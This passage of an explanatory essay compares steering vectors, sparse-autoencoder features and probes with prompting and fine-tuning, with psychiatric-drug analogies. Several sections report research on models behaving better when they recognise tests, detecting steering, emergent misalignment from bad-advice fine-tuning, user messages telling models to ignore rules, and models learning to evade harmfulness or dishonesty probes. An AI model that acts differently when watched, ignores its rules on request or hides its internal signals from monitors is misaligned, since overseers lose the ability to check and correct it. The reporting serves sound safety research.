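Removing A lowers the score by 2, although A had contributed 4. *Copy Suppression* (Callum McDougall and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in GPT-2 that works roughly like this. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda, 2024) found compensation in several families of models, but it was usually partial and varied a lot from one text to another, so it is hard to correct for. A researcher who removes a part and sees little change can't conclude that the part contributes little.

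Large models also sometimes recover from steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers steered Llama 3.3 70B towards topics unrelated to the question. The model sometimes broke off, wrote that it had gone wrong and started a better answer while the steering was still on. Smaller models did this less often. This recovery is useful against steering attacks but can interfere with steering used as a safety measure.

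Brains compensate too, but over a longer time and by changing themselves. Common antidepressants raise serotonin within hours, and the cells that release it respond by firing less. This response weakens over the following weeks, which is one proposed reason why the benefit is delayed. Long treatment with drugs that block dopamine receptors can make the remaining dopamine signalling more sensitive, and many psychiatrists think this contributes to the involuntary movements that some patients develop after months or years. A trial of six or eight weeks can miss effects that take this long to appear.

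A language model with fixed weights doesn't build up tolerance in this way. Its compensation happens within a single calculation or answer, and every conversation starts from the same weights. Developers can therefore measure the compensation before release if they test enough kinds of text. They would have to measure it again after any further training, which can teach the rest of the network to work around the change.

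## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Even a precise steering vector is of little use to a developer if a sentence in the prompt or a short round of fine-tuning works better. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) was the first large benchmark to compare these methods directly, and prompting easily outperformed the others.

### How AxBench keeps score

Wu and colleagues used two layers in each of two open Google models, the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from published lists of sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature labels. The model had to answer an ordinary request and work the concept into its answer. Methods that needed training could learn from 72 answers that contained the concept and 72 ordinary ones.

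A second language model then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: how well it includes the concept (c), how relevant it is to the request (r), and how fluent it is (f). The score is the harmonic mean of the ratings:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any question makes the whole score zero. Jørgensen and Hansen, who later ran the benchmark on SAE features they chose themselves, give examples. A model steered towards alcohol was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered correctly, then advised the user to drink responsibly, and scored 1.5. A model steered towards China was asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, and described the sights of Beijing. The answer was clearly about China, but the judge rated it 0 for relevance, so its overall score was 0.

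The right steering strength varies, so Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept. They chose the one that worked best on five requests and scored it on five others. For prompting, they had a language model write an instruction about the concept and put that instruction before the request.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.89 |
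| LoReFT (fine-tuning that learns a small change to the activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | not tested | 0.68 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with thin matrices) | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 (a steering vector trained on the examples) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Difference of averages | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Linear probe used as a steering vector | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

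The best fine-tuning method did as well as prompting on the smaller model. Prompting led only on the larger model, which is better at following instructions. SAEs did badly even though the concepts came from their own feature labels, which should have given them an advantage if the labels were accurate.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text, measured as the chance that it scores a text with the concept higher than a text without it. The linear probe scored 0.94, about as high as any method they tried, but its direction was nearly useless for steering. They then used the labelled examples to pick the SAE feature that best detected each concept. This improved detection from 0.70 to 0.92 but made steering very slightly worse. This is a clear case of a variable that researchers can read accurately but can't use for control.

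### Better features or easier concepts

SAE researchers could reply that AxBench had used the wrong features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) proposed a way to find the right ones. They use a feature's direction to work out which words it should make more likely. Then they amplify the feature while running the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and check whether any of those words become likely. A feature that passes has a high "output score".

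One feature in an early layer of Gemma 2 responded reliably to the word "primary" but had an output score near zero. Steering strongly with it made the model write "school" over and over. A feature for hair in a later layer passed the output-score test, and steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write a sensible sentence about a girl with messy hair. Features that respond to a word and also make the model produce it were rare.

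With only the high-scoring features, SAE steering scored 0.55 and 0.47 at the two layers of the 9-billion-parameter model, where AxBench had reported 0.19 and 0.14. These scores are close to LoRA's and about half of prompting's. Arad and colleagues scored 0.29 and 0.39 without the filter, so it explains only part of the gain, and most of the improvement at the later layer came from some other difference in the set-up. The filter also discards features, and each AxBench concept came with only one, so the new averages seem to leave out the concepts that were hardest to steer towards.

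Jørgensen and Hansen published a second rebuttal in May 2026. They had already matched SAE features to forum tags, and this time they kept only the 50 best matches for each forum and steered Gemma 2 9B towards those tags. Steering's scores came close to LoRA's in several forums, but prompting still scored higher when they reran it on the same tags.

It's hard to tell how much of the SAEs' improvement came from labels that describe their features better. AxBench had already used labelled data to choose features, without success. But it fixed each concept first and then looked for a feature, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could keep whichever pairs of concept and feature matched best. They also required a tag to appear at least 50 times, which favours common topics. Prompting scored higher on these tags than on AxBench-style labels, so the concepts were probably easier for every method. When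 the researchers dropped the output score, the one part of their procedure that measures a feature's effect on the output, results got only modestly worse.

Most of the gain therefore seems to come from picking topics that the SAE happens to represent well. This still has some value, because features that track a topic, such as baseball in forum posts, often do produce it when amplified. But a developer who wants to reduce flattery can't switch to a topic that the SAE represents better.

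Tuning explains less of the difference between the two papers' results than the rebuttal suggests. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but the AxBench paper describes choosing a strength for every concept. Jørgensen and Hansen did choose more carefully, judging each strength by 15 answers instead of five. Their comparison with LoRA also favors SAEs, because it uses the old LoRA score from AxBench. If simpler labels helped prompting, they would probably have helped LoRA too.

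Some of the low scores may be judging errors. When one model was steered towards "training" and asked to draw a house in text characters, it built the house out of the word "hypertrophy" (muscle growth), but the judge gave the drawing 0 for the concept.

### Training a vector to steer

Nobody has to take a steering vector from an SAE or from a difference of averages. Researchers can also start with an arbitrary vector and adjust it until the model gives the answers they want. The Stanford group behind AxBench pursued this in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025). Their method, RePS, uses pairs of answers to the same request, one with the concept and one without. Training adjusts the vector w so that adding it makes the first answer more likely than the second, and removing it does the opposite. To remove it, they subtract whatever part of the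 activation x points along w:

x′ = x − (max(0, x·w) / |w|²) w

If x = (3, 1) and w = (2, 0), then x·w = 6 and |w|² = 4. Subtracting 6/4 × w = (3, 0) from x leaves (0, 1).

The vectors did far better than SAE features, and they stayed a nearly constant distance behind prompting as the models grew.

| Model | Prompting | RePS vector | Vector as a share of prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 83% |
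| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.08 | 0.89 | 83% |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 1.49 | 1.23 | 83% |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 24 | 1.55 | 1.27 | 82% |

The choice of layer matters a good deal. The steering vector scored higher than prompting at layer 10 of the smallest model (0.76 against 0.70) but much lower at layer 31 of the 9-billion-parameter model (0.62 against 1.07).

It's debatable whether a win for RePS would count as a win for mechanistic methods. RePS's only assumption about the model's internals is that one direction at one layer is enough. Everything else comes from rewarding desired outputs, so the method is close to behavioural training with a few thousand adjustable parameters.

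Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, have a better claim to have used some understanding. They asked what a successful prompt does to the activations. To find out, they ran the same answer through the model with and without the instruction in front of it and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction changed the activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Ordinary steering, which adds the same vector everywhere, does nothing of the kind. So they let the strength depend on the activation at each token:

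x′ = x + αλ(x)v, where λ(x) = max(0, w·x + b)

They trained v, w and b to make the steered activations resemble the prompted ones. When they did this at every layer, the method scored 1.12 on Gemma 2 9B, just ahead of prompting's 1.08, and 0.87 against 0.73 on the 2-billion model. Their comparisons also show which idea did the work. These are the scores on the larger model:

| | Trained on the desired answers | Trained to imitate prompted activations |
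|---|---|---|
| Same strength at every token | 0.76 | 1.05 |
| Strength set at each token | 0.83 | 1.12 |

Setting the steering strength separately for each token adds about 0.07, while imitating the prompt's effect adds about 0.3. On the smaller model the pattern is less clear, and neither change helps without the other. The method passes the choice test, since nobody would have designed it without looking at how prompts change activations. It is a slightly odd success for steering, because it outperforms prompting by imitating it.

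The same approach did well with personality traits. For flattery and two other traits, Heyman and Vandeputte compared methods at the level of coherence prompting achieved. Steering expressed the traits more strongly than prompting in Qwen 2.5 7B (84 against 72 on a 100-point scale) and about equally in two Llama models. Steering did worse with strict instructions about format. On Gemma 2 9B, a prompt got the format right 86% of the time and the best steering method 72%. Some of these instructions contain a number, such as how many sections to write, which a single vector can't express. Using a prompt and a vector together raised accuracy to 93%.

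A broader test also makes the win on AxBench look less impressive. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the two Gemma 2 models. In one part of the study, on the smaller model, Heyman and Vandeputte's steering method raised the concept rating by 1.31 points but lowered the relevance of the answers by 0.48. Prompting raised the concept rating by 0.96 points and lowered relevance by only 0.11. LoRA fell in between on both measures. When Yang and colleagues combined eleven measures of side effects, they found that on both models, any steering method that had a stronger effect than prompting also did more damage.

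Prompting also carried over to other languages better than steering did. With requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, prompting kept all of its advantage over the unsteered 2-billion-parameter model. Heyman and Vandeputte's method kept 92% of its advantage, and the difference of averages kept 46%.

### Broad traits and exact words

AxBench's concepts come from SAE labels, which tend to describe particular words and topics. Developers more often worry about traits such as flattery, and steering may be better suited to those. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) tested this by asking for the same kind of behaviour at three levels of detail. At the broadest level, the model should express autonomy; at the next, it should do so by presenting decisions as its own; and at the most detailed, it has to use the word "self-authored". The scoring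 is like AxBench's, except that ratings go up to 4. The scores below are for Gemma 2 9B, averaged over personality, sentiment and style of language.

| Method | Broad trait | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Difference of averages | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

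On this model, steering works as well as prompting for broad traits, and even the simple difference of averages does well. For exact wording, the difference of averages does no better than the unmodified model. This would make sense if a vector mostly shifts the general tendency of an answer, because many different words can express autonomy but only one passes the strictest test. This may also partly explain why steering did poorly on AxBench.

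The tie doesn't hold on Qwen 2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B, where a prompt with three examples beat every steering method even for broad traits (3.08 against 2.79 for the RePS vector on Qwen, and 3.33 against 2.87 on Llama). Xu and colleagues did not test SAE features or fine-tuning.

The most favourable result for SAEs is from November 2026. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, had models ask a question about a debate topic and steered them towards one of seven kinds, such as questions about causes, evidence or alternatives. The method starts by recording how often each SAE feature is active in thousands of examples of each kind. If a feature is active with probability p in one set of texts and q in another, the difference between the sets on that feature is

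j = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no event, in bits. A feature with p = 0.5 and q = 0.1 contributes about 0.15 bits, and a feature that is equally active in both sets contributes nothing. Morise then builds the steering vector from a limited number of features so as to bring the total difference from the target texts down as far as possible.

On Gemma 2 9B, steering beat a prompt for five of the seven kinds of question. At the better of two layers, an average of 95% of the steered questions were of the intended kind, compared with 82% for the prompt. Much of the gap comes from questions about scope, where steering succeeded 93% of the time and the prompt 26%. Without those questions, the averages are 95% for steering and 91% for the prompt.

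A result as bad as 26% suggests that the prompt's description of a question about scope didn't match the judge's criteria. Steering had an advantage here because Morise used the same language model to filter the thousands of training examples and to judge the results. The vector could reflect the judge's criteria through those examples, while the prompt contained only a description. Morise also reports the best steering result from a range of strengths and settings. I expect that adding a few approved examples to the prompt would close much of the gap, but Morise doesn't test this or compare steering with fine-tuning.

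### Is prompting a fair rival?

Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers trained these models to follow instructions. An instruction draws on extensive earlier training, while a steering vector is made with a few dozen examples or none.

The usual reply is that users need whatever works, even if prompting has had a head start. A doctor choosing between two treatments doesn't make allowances for the newer one just because psychiatrists have had decades to learn how to use the older one. Prompting's advantage is also likely to grow. Its scores rose steeply from the smallest Gemma model to the largest, though the larger models also had longer answers and a different set of concepts. All these experiments used open models with at most 27 billion parameters, and the strongest models of late 2026 follow instructions far better.

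These comparisons also favored steering in some ways, because researchers searched for the best strength and sometimes the best layer, while the prompt was usually a first attempt by another language model. The prompt's wording affects the results. When Yang and colleagues replaced the tailored prompts with one fixed instruction that named the concept, the gain in the concept rating fell from 0.96 to 0.77, and the loss of relevance nearly tripled. A developer who spent as long on the prompt as researchers spend on a vector would probably do better than the published baselines.

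The objection is more convincing if the aim is to learn about the model. A prompt about baseball will make a model write about baseball whether or not anyone understands how, so its success isn't evidence that a feature is labelled correctly. Jørgensen and Hansen accept that prompting is hard to match in practice and describe feature steering as "controlled damage", useful mainly for checking labels. For that purpose, steering the labelled feature only has to work better than steering a random one. But the claim that understanding a model gives better control over it is about practice, so to test that claim, steering should also be compared with prompting.

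### Where a prompt is a poor substitute

Other text can override a prompt. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this by giving models 20 rules about what to leave out of their answers, then having users' messages tell the models to ignore those rules. On Gemma 3 27B, the best placement of the prompt scored 0.28 out of 2, while a RePS steering vector that suppressed the forbidden content scored 0.73. On Gemma 3 12B, the scores were 0.43 and 0.87. Prompting got worse as the models got larger, presumably because a model that is better at following instructions also follows the user's instruction to ignore the rule.

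In a separate test without attackers, prompting suppressed concepts better than the vector did (1.26 against 1.03 on the largest model), so the vector is useful mainly when users are hostile. Its advantage also depends on the attack. When the attacker filled the prompt with examples of broken rules, the vector did about as well as an instruction placed after the user's text, though that instruction can leak to the user. The experiments didn't include a model fine-tuned to follow the rules, which many developers would try first.

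The case for steering is stronger in safety evaluations. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, which makes the result hard to trust. A developer could write in the prompt that the situation is real, but people rarely say this in real situations, so it might make the model more suspicious. Fine-tuning the model to stop mentioning tests might only teach it to keep quiet about them, and the developer would then be evaluating a different model from the one to be released. Steering lets the developer suppress the model's internal signs that it is being tested, see whether its behaviour changes, and then switch the steering off.

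The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a test that Anthropic ran before releasing the model in 2025. Researchers found internal representations associated with recognising an artificial scenario, used steering to suppress them and repeated some of the safety tests. The model misbehaved more often in some of them, which suggests that part of its good conduct had depended on recognising the test. But steering may instead have disturbed the model more generally, since even random vectors can weaken refusals. Researchers can check this by steering with random vectors of the same strength.

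An experiment with a planted behaviour gives cleaner evidence. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Tim Hua, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a model to write code in a particular style only when it seemed to be under evaluation. They then built a steering vector from the model as it was before this training. With the vector, the model wrote code as it did in normal use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. The researchers knew how the model behaved outside tests because they had trained it that way, so they could confirm that steering had revealed the right behaviour. A developer evaluating a new model doesn't have this knowledge and so can't make the same check.

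Steering may not work equally well on every model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering towards an "evaluation" direction made models say more often that they were being tested, but the size of the increase varied a lot between models. Most models rarely said so without steering, which left little room to show that steering in the opposite direction reduces it. Qwen3-32B returned empty answers at some strengths and layers.

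A model might also detect the steering. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes fine-tuning seven open models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations. The best model detected steering 95.5% of the time on concepts not covered in training, with no false alarms on unsteered text. Learning to detect steering did not make the models more resistant to it, and on a test of factual questions they became easier to steer. These models were trained specifically to detect steering, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models can. But if a model did learn to recognise steering, using steering to hide a test from it could reveal the test.

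## Using knowledge of the mechanism to improve training

Developers can use what they know about a model's internals to change what it learns from training. Psychiatrists have tried something similar with D-cycloserine, a tuberculosis antibiotic that doesn't reduce anxiety on its own.

### A drug that helps people learn

Animal research linked the learning in exposure therapy to the NMDA receptor, which ketamine blocks and the antibiotic D-cycloserine partly activates. According to *Neuroenhancement of Exposure Therapy in Anxiety Disorders*, D-cycloserine seems to help the brain retain what it learns during exposure. Nobody would have given an antibiotic to people with phobias without knowing about the link to the NMDA receptor, so D-cycloserine easily passes the choice test.

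Kerry Ressler and colleagues published the first human trial in 2004. According to *Does D-Cycloserine Enhance Exposure Therapy for Anxiety Disorders in Humans?*, 27 people with a fear of heights had two sessions in a virtual glass elevator. Before each session, 10 took a placebo, 8 took 50 mg of the drug and 9 took 500 mg. Those on the drug improved more on almost all the main measures, including fear of heights in the real world, and the dose made no significant difference. In a simple comparison of the 17 people on the drug with the 10 on placebo, a difference is significant only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, so a trial this small could get a significant result only by finding a large effect.

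Later trials were much less impressive. *D-Cycloserine as an augmentation strategy for cognitive behavioral therapy of anxiety disorders*, a 2013 review, lists successes in social anxiety but also a failed replication in fear of heights. In the largest trial up to then, patients on the drug improved faster but were no more likely to respond in the end.

In 2017 David Mataix-Cols and colleagues pooled the individual records of 1,047 patients from 21 trials. D-cycloserine's advantage was about 0.25 standard deviations at the end of treatment, with no clear advantage halfway through or at follow-up. *D-cycloserine augmentation of behavior therapy for anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorders* (Bürkner, Bittner and colleagues, 2017) combined the published results of 23 studies and found an even smaller advantage, 0.12, with an interval that just included zero.

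Part of the decline is probably the usual shrinking of effects when larger trials follow a small, exciting one. Therapy may also leave the drug little to add. In the earlier simple model of exposure, a patient who treats the therapy room as the old situation loses a fraction α of the remaining fear at each session. Suppose the drug raises α from 0.3 to 0.45.

| Sessions | Fear left without the drug | Fear left with the drug | Difference |
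|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 12 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

A drug that speeds up learning would look good after two sessions, as in 2004, and nearly useless after a full course. This explanation fits the faster improvement in the large early trial, but it fits the pooled data less well, because the benefit should have been clearest halfway through treatment.

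Researchers also suspected that the drug strengthens whatever the patient learns, which could be the fear itself if a session ends while the patient is still terrified. *Dose Timing of D-Cycloserine to Augment Exposure Therapy for Social Anxiety Disorder* tested this idea in 152 adults. The drug helped when patients took it before or after every session. It didn't help when they took it only after sessions that ended with low fear, although this should have worked best if the idea were right. *New Agents in the Treatment of Psychiatric Disorders* reports that another trial, with 169 participants, found no benefit from adding the drug to 12 sessions of group therapy.

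The theory led researchers to a treatment they would not otherwise have tried, but the treatment probably adds little to ordinary exposure therapy. We know this because the trials gave both groups the same therapy and varied only the pill. Methods that combine interpretability with training similarly need to be compared with ordinary training that uses as much data and computing.

### The villain in the training data

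Many of these methods try to prevent emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues described in early 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Emergent misalignment is a good test case because a method has to stop the bad behaviour from spreading while still letting the model learn its task.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. The researchers, at OpenAI, worked as follows:

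1. Fine-tune the model on 6,000 examples of bad advice in one area, such as car maintenance.
2. Run the model from before and after this training on 44 test questions, and record how active each sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature is.
3. Out of 2.1 million features, keep the 1,000 whose activity rose most.
4. Steer the original model with each of these, and keep the ten that cause the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

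The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues named "toxic persona", was most active on text in which morally questionable characters speak. Adding it made the original model malicious, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and could also use them to increase or reduce misalignment.

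Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters, including villains, from its original training text. Villains tend to give bad advice, so training the model on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate them when it answers other questions too.

The damage was easy to repair. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not quite returned to normal after 180 steps.

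This repair was ordinary behavioural training that didn't use the persona features. The features were more useful as a warning. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, though the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. A developer who saw this increase could check the data.

Developers may also be able to avoid the problem by stopping training sooner. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined copies of models saved at intervals during training on insecure code. In the seven runs that produced misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task before any misalignment was detectable. The lowest figure was 75%, so stopping early can leave a fair amount of the skill unlearned.

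### Supplying the trait during training

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) steered finished models and also proposed a stranger way to prevent an unwanted trait. To stop a model from becoming evil, developers add a direction for evil to its activations during fine-tuning, then remove it afterward.

This vector is the difference between two averages, one taken over the model's answers when it is instructed to be evil and the other over its answers to the same questions when it is instructed to be helpful.

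A toy calculation shows why this might work. Suppose that a model's level of evil is the sum of what its weights and the vector supply, and that the model fits the training data best when this sum is 4. Without the vector, training raises the weights' share from 0 to 4. If the vector already supplies 4, the weights can stay at 0, and the evil disappears when developers remove the vector. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives much the same explanation.

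Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested the method independently. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. One alternative they tested was inoculation prompting, which applies the same idea by including an instruction to be evil in the prompt throughout training and removing it afterwards. Another was to mix in harmless question-and-answer examples, equal to 5% of the training data. They chose these either at random or by picking answers to which an aligned model assigned a much higher probability than misaligned models did. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

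| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Bad answers in the trained area |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Random harmless examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Selected harmless examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

The last column measures bad advice in the trained area. This stands in for whatever a customer wants the model to learn, so a good method leaves the figure high.

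The persona vector prevented misalignment slightly better than the selected examples and kept the answers more coherent, but it also stopped the model from learning much of what the training was meant to teach. Most scores come from single runs, so the small difference in misalignment, 0.8% versus 1.0%, may be due to chance. Both methods needed few resources. Computing the vector took less than an hour on one graphics processor, while the examples added 5% to the training data and required some scoring beforehand.

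The vector did much worse in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Ordinary training raised a smaller model's accuracy on maths problems from 66% to 91%. Accuracy stayed at 66% with the evil vector at low strength and fell to 38% at high strength. The vector probably spoiled the attempts the model was meant to learn from. Mixing in harmless examples did no damage.

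Kaczér and colleagues' main comparison did not include a random vector of the same length. This gap matters because weights that adapt to a large disturbance may behave differently once it is removed, whatever its direction.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer use for such vectors. Inoculation prompting fails if no prompt can bring out the unwanted trait, for example when a model refuses to write hate speech. Adding a vector worked in two of three such cases. But the researchers did well in all three when they replaced the vector with a small set of extra weights, which they trained on examples of the trait and removed at the end. This suggests that supplying the trait during training matters more than finding a direction for it.

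### Blocking a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, does the reverse by removing the unwanted direction from the activations during training, much as RePS does to suppress a concept in a finished model. The model then has to learn the task without that direction. Developers remove it both when the model computes its answer and when they calculate the changes to its weights. They stop removing it after training, hoping that the model has not learned to use it.

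Casademunt and colleagues reported that the method cut misaligned answers about tenfold. Riché and colleagues tested their own implementation in nine settings, which covered emergent misalignment and traits such as flattery and hate speech. On average, inoculation prompting and adding a vector each gave a better balance between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one. But the confidence intervals were wide and the ranking changed between settings, so it is too early to reject the method.

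*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) describes a similar method, tested with a good control. The researchers fine-tuned a medical language model while blocking SAE features related to artefacts in the data, which improved its predictions. When they instead blocked the same number of features related to mortality, the predictions got worse, so the gain can't have come merely from blocking some features.

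Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, ran even better controls on emergent misalignment. They used a procedure like OpenAI's to find 20 features in Llama 3.1 8B that could both cause and repair misalignment. Instead of removing the features, they added a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = task loss + λ Σ max(0, z − z₀)²

Here z is a feature's activity in the model during training, z₀ is its activity in the original model on the same text, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a feature's activity rises from 1 to 3, the penalty is 4; if it falls to 0.5, there is none. (For features that become less active in misaligned models, the penalty works the other way round.)

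Averaged over six kinds of bad advice and insecure code, this reduced misalignment by 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models gave the bad advice they were trained to give about 4% less often. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then repeated the training with the wrong targets:

- Penalising 20 random features did not reduce misalignment.
- Penalising the 20 features that had changed most, without testing what they did, reduced it only partly.
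- Penalising the right 20 features, but with the directions shuffled, worked much less well than the correct version.

The method passed tests it could have failed, so the claim about which features matter seems to contribute to its success. It also gave a better balance than inoculation prompting, persona vectors and a penalty for drifting from the original model's outputs. The comparison did not include mixing in harmless examples, the ordinary method that worked very well for Kaczér and colleagues.

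The protection wore off with longer training. After two passes through the financial advice data with a moderately strong penalty, about 32% of answers were misaligned again, compared with around 40% after one pass without any penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu searched the retrained model and found other features that could now steer misalignment. Penalising these as well kept misalignment lower. Longer training had apparently produced the same behaviour through different features, much as networks compensate when researchers disable one part.

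### Rewarding what a probe reads

Internal features can also tell a model what to do more of. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used them to reduce hallucinations, or made-up facts, in Gemma 3 12B. The researchers, at Goodfire, proceeded in four steps:

1. Gemma writes long factual answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, marks the false claims.
2. The researchers train probes to predict these verdicts from Gemma's activations.
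3. When the probes flag a claim, Gemma has to keep it, retract it or correct it.
4. Other probes estimate whether the retraction or correction is a good one, and their estimate is the main part of the reward.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from Gemma making fewer false claims by itself after training, and 13 came from corrections directly resolving false claims. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which reduced hallucinations in the rest of the answer. Even without the training, the same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%.

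When no corrections were inserted, Gemma made about 63 factual claims per answer both before and after training, so it did not simply become more cautious.

The probes also seem to detect information that Gemma can't easily put into words. Prasad and colleagues had the untrained model write 256 possible corrections for each false claim, then chose among them using either the probes or Gemma's own ratings. The corrections chosen with the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than those chosen with Gemma's ratings.

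The obvious alternative is to reward Gemma using Gemini's verdicts directly. Prasad and colleagues estimate that this would have cost about $344,000 for the first 300 training steps, while the probes cost about $3,800. Their main experiments did not include a model trained on Gemini's verdicts, even briefly, or one rewarded using an irrelevant feature. The case for the method therefore rests mostly on its lower price. The probes can imitate Gemini's verdicts because Gemma's activations contain information about whether a claim is true. Using them doesn't require knowing how Gemma comes to make things up.

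### Training a model to fool the probe

A probe for dishonesty is useful partly because training has not pushed the model to evade it. If developers reward a low reading, the model may become honest, or it may represent dishonesty in a way that the probe misses. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on signals like this "the most forbidden technique".

Evasion doesn't take any cunning. Suppose a harmful answer produces the activation (3, 0), and later layers write something harmful whenever the two numbers add up to 3. A probe that looks only at the first number has the score

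z = h₁ − 1

and training tries to reduce the loss max(0, 1 + z). At (3, 0) the loss is 3. If training moves the activation to (0, 3), the loss is 0, but the two numbers still add up to 3 and the answer is just as harmful.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows this happening in real models. The researchers used harmfulness probes as the training signal for two models that readily answered harmful requests. When they kept the probes fixed, the loss fell to zero, but the models' harmfulness stayed above 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they updated the probes after every training step, harmfulness dropped substantially. The same approach raised another model's honesty under pressure from 47% to between 63% and 75%, depending on the kind of probe.

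Updating the probes might have taught the models to hide these concepts from probes in general. To check, the researchers trained new linear probes on the finished models. The new probes detected harmful text about as well as before, scoring 0.85 to 0.90 compared with 0.88 and 0.89 originally, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Scores for detecting dishonesty stayed at 0.98 or 0.99.

They also compared their method with direct preference optimisation, a standard way to train on pairs of better and worse answers. With the same pairs, the probe method balanced safety and usefulness better when data was scarce, and about equally well with 5,000 pairs. But it probably used more computation, because it also has to generate new answers and update the probes at every step. The fixed probes are a partial control, but they don't show what an up-to-date probe for an unrelated concept would have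 done.

The safer models almost never refused a harmful request outright, and their answers were often odd. One responded to a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, a "bomb dish". Others produced broken text, which made up a large share of one model's answers. A probe can penalise harm without indicating what a good answer looks like. The honesty training didn't have this problem, and the answers stayed coherent.

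The training method seems to matter too. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), the original probe kept working after preference training but not after training on example answers. New probes were highly accurate in both cases. The paper acknowledges that the models may still have had toxic representations and just stopped expressing them.

Prasad and colleagues protected their reward differently, by running the probes only on the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it reads the text written by the model in training. The trained model therefore can't mislead the probes by changing its own activations. It could still learn to write text that the probes misjudge, as could any model trained on a judge's scores.

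Supporters of this research point out that all training rewards some imperfect stand-in for what developers want. Rewarding answers that people like can produce flattery, for example, but developers still do it. Supporters also argue that training tends to produce whichever solution is easiest to learn, so if a model can easily learn the task without the unwanted trait, training is unlikely to teach it to evade the constraint. *BLOCK-EM* partly supports this, since the constraint held for one pass through the data and then began to fail.

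Critics worry more that developers who train on every internal signal they can find will have no independent way to check the result. The success of the new probes is only partly reassuring, because the researchers trained them on answers already labelled as harmful or dishonest. A developer who fears that a model is deceiving people in some unknown way has no such labels, and would need to have kept at least one good detector out of training.

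## How far a comparison between psychiatry and AI models holds

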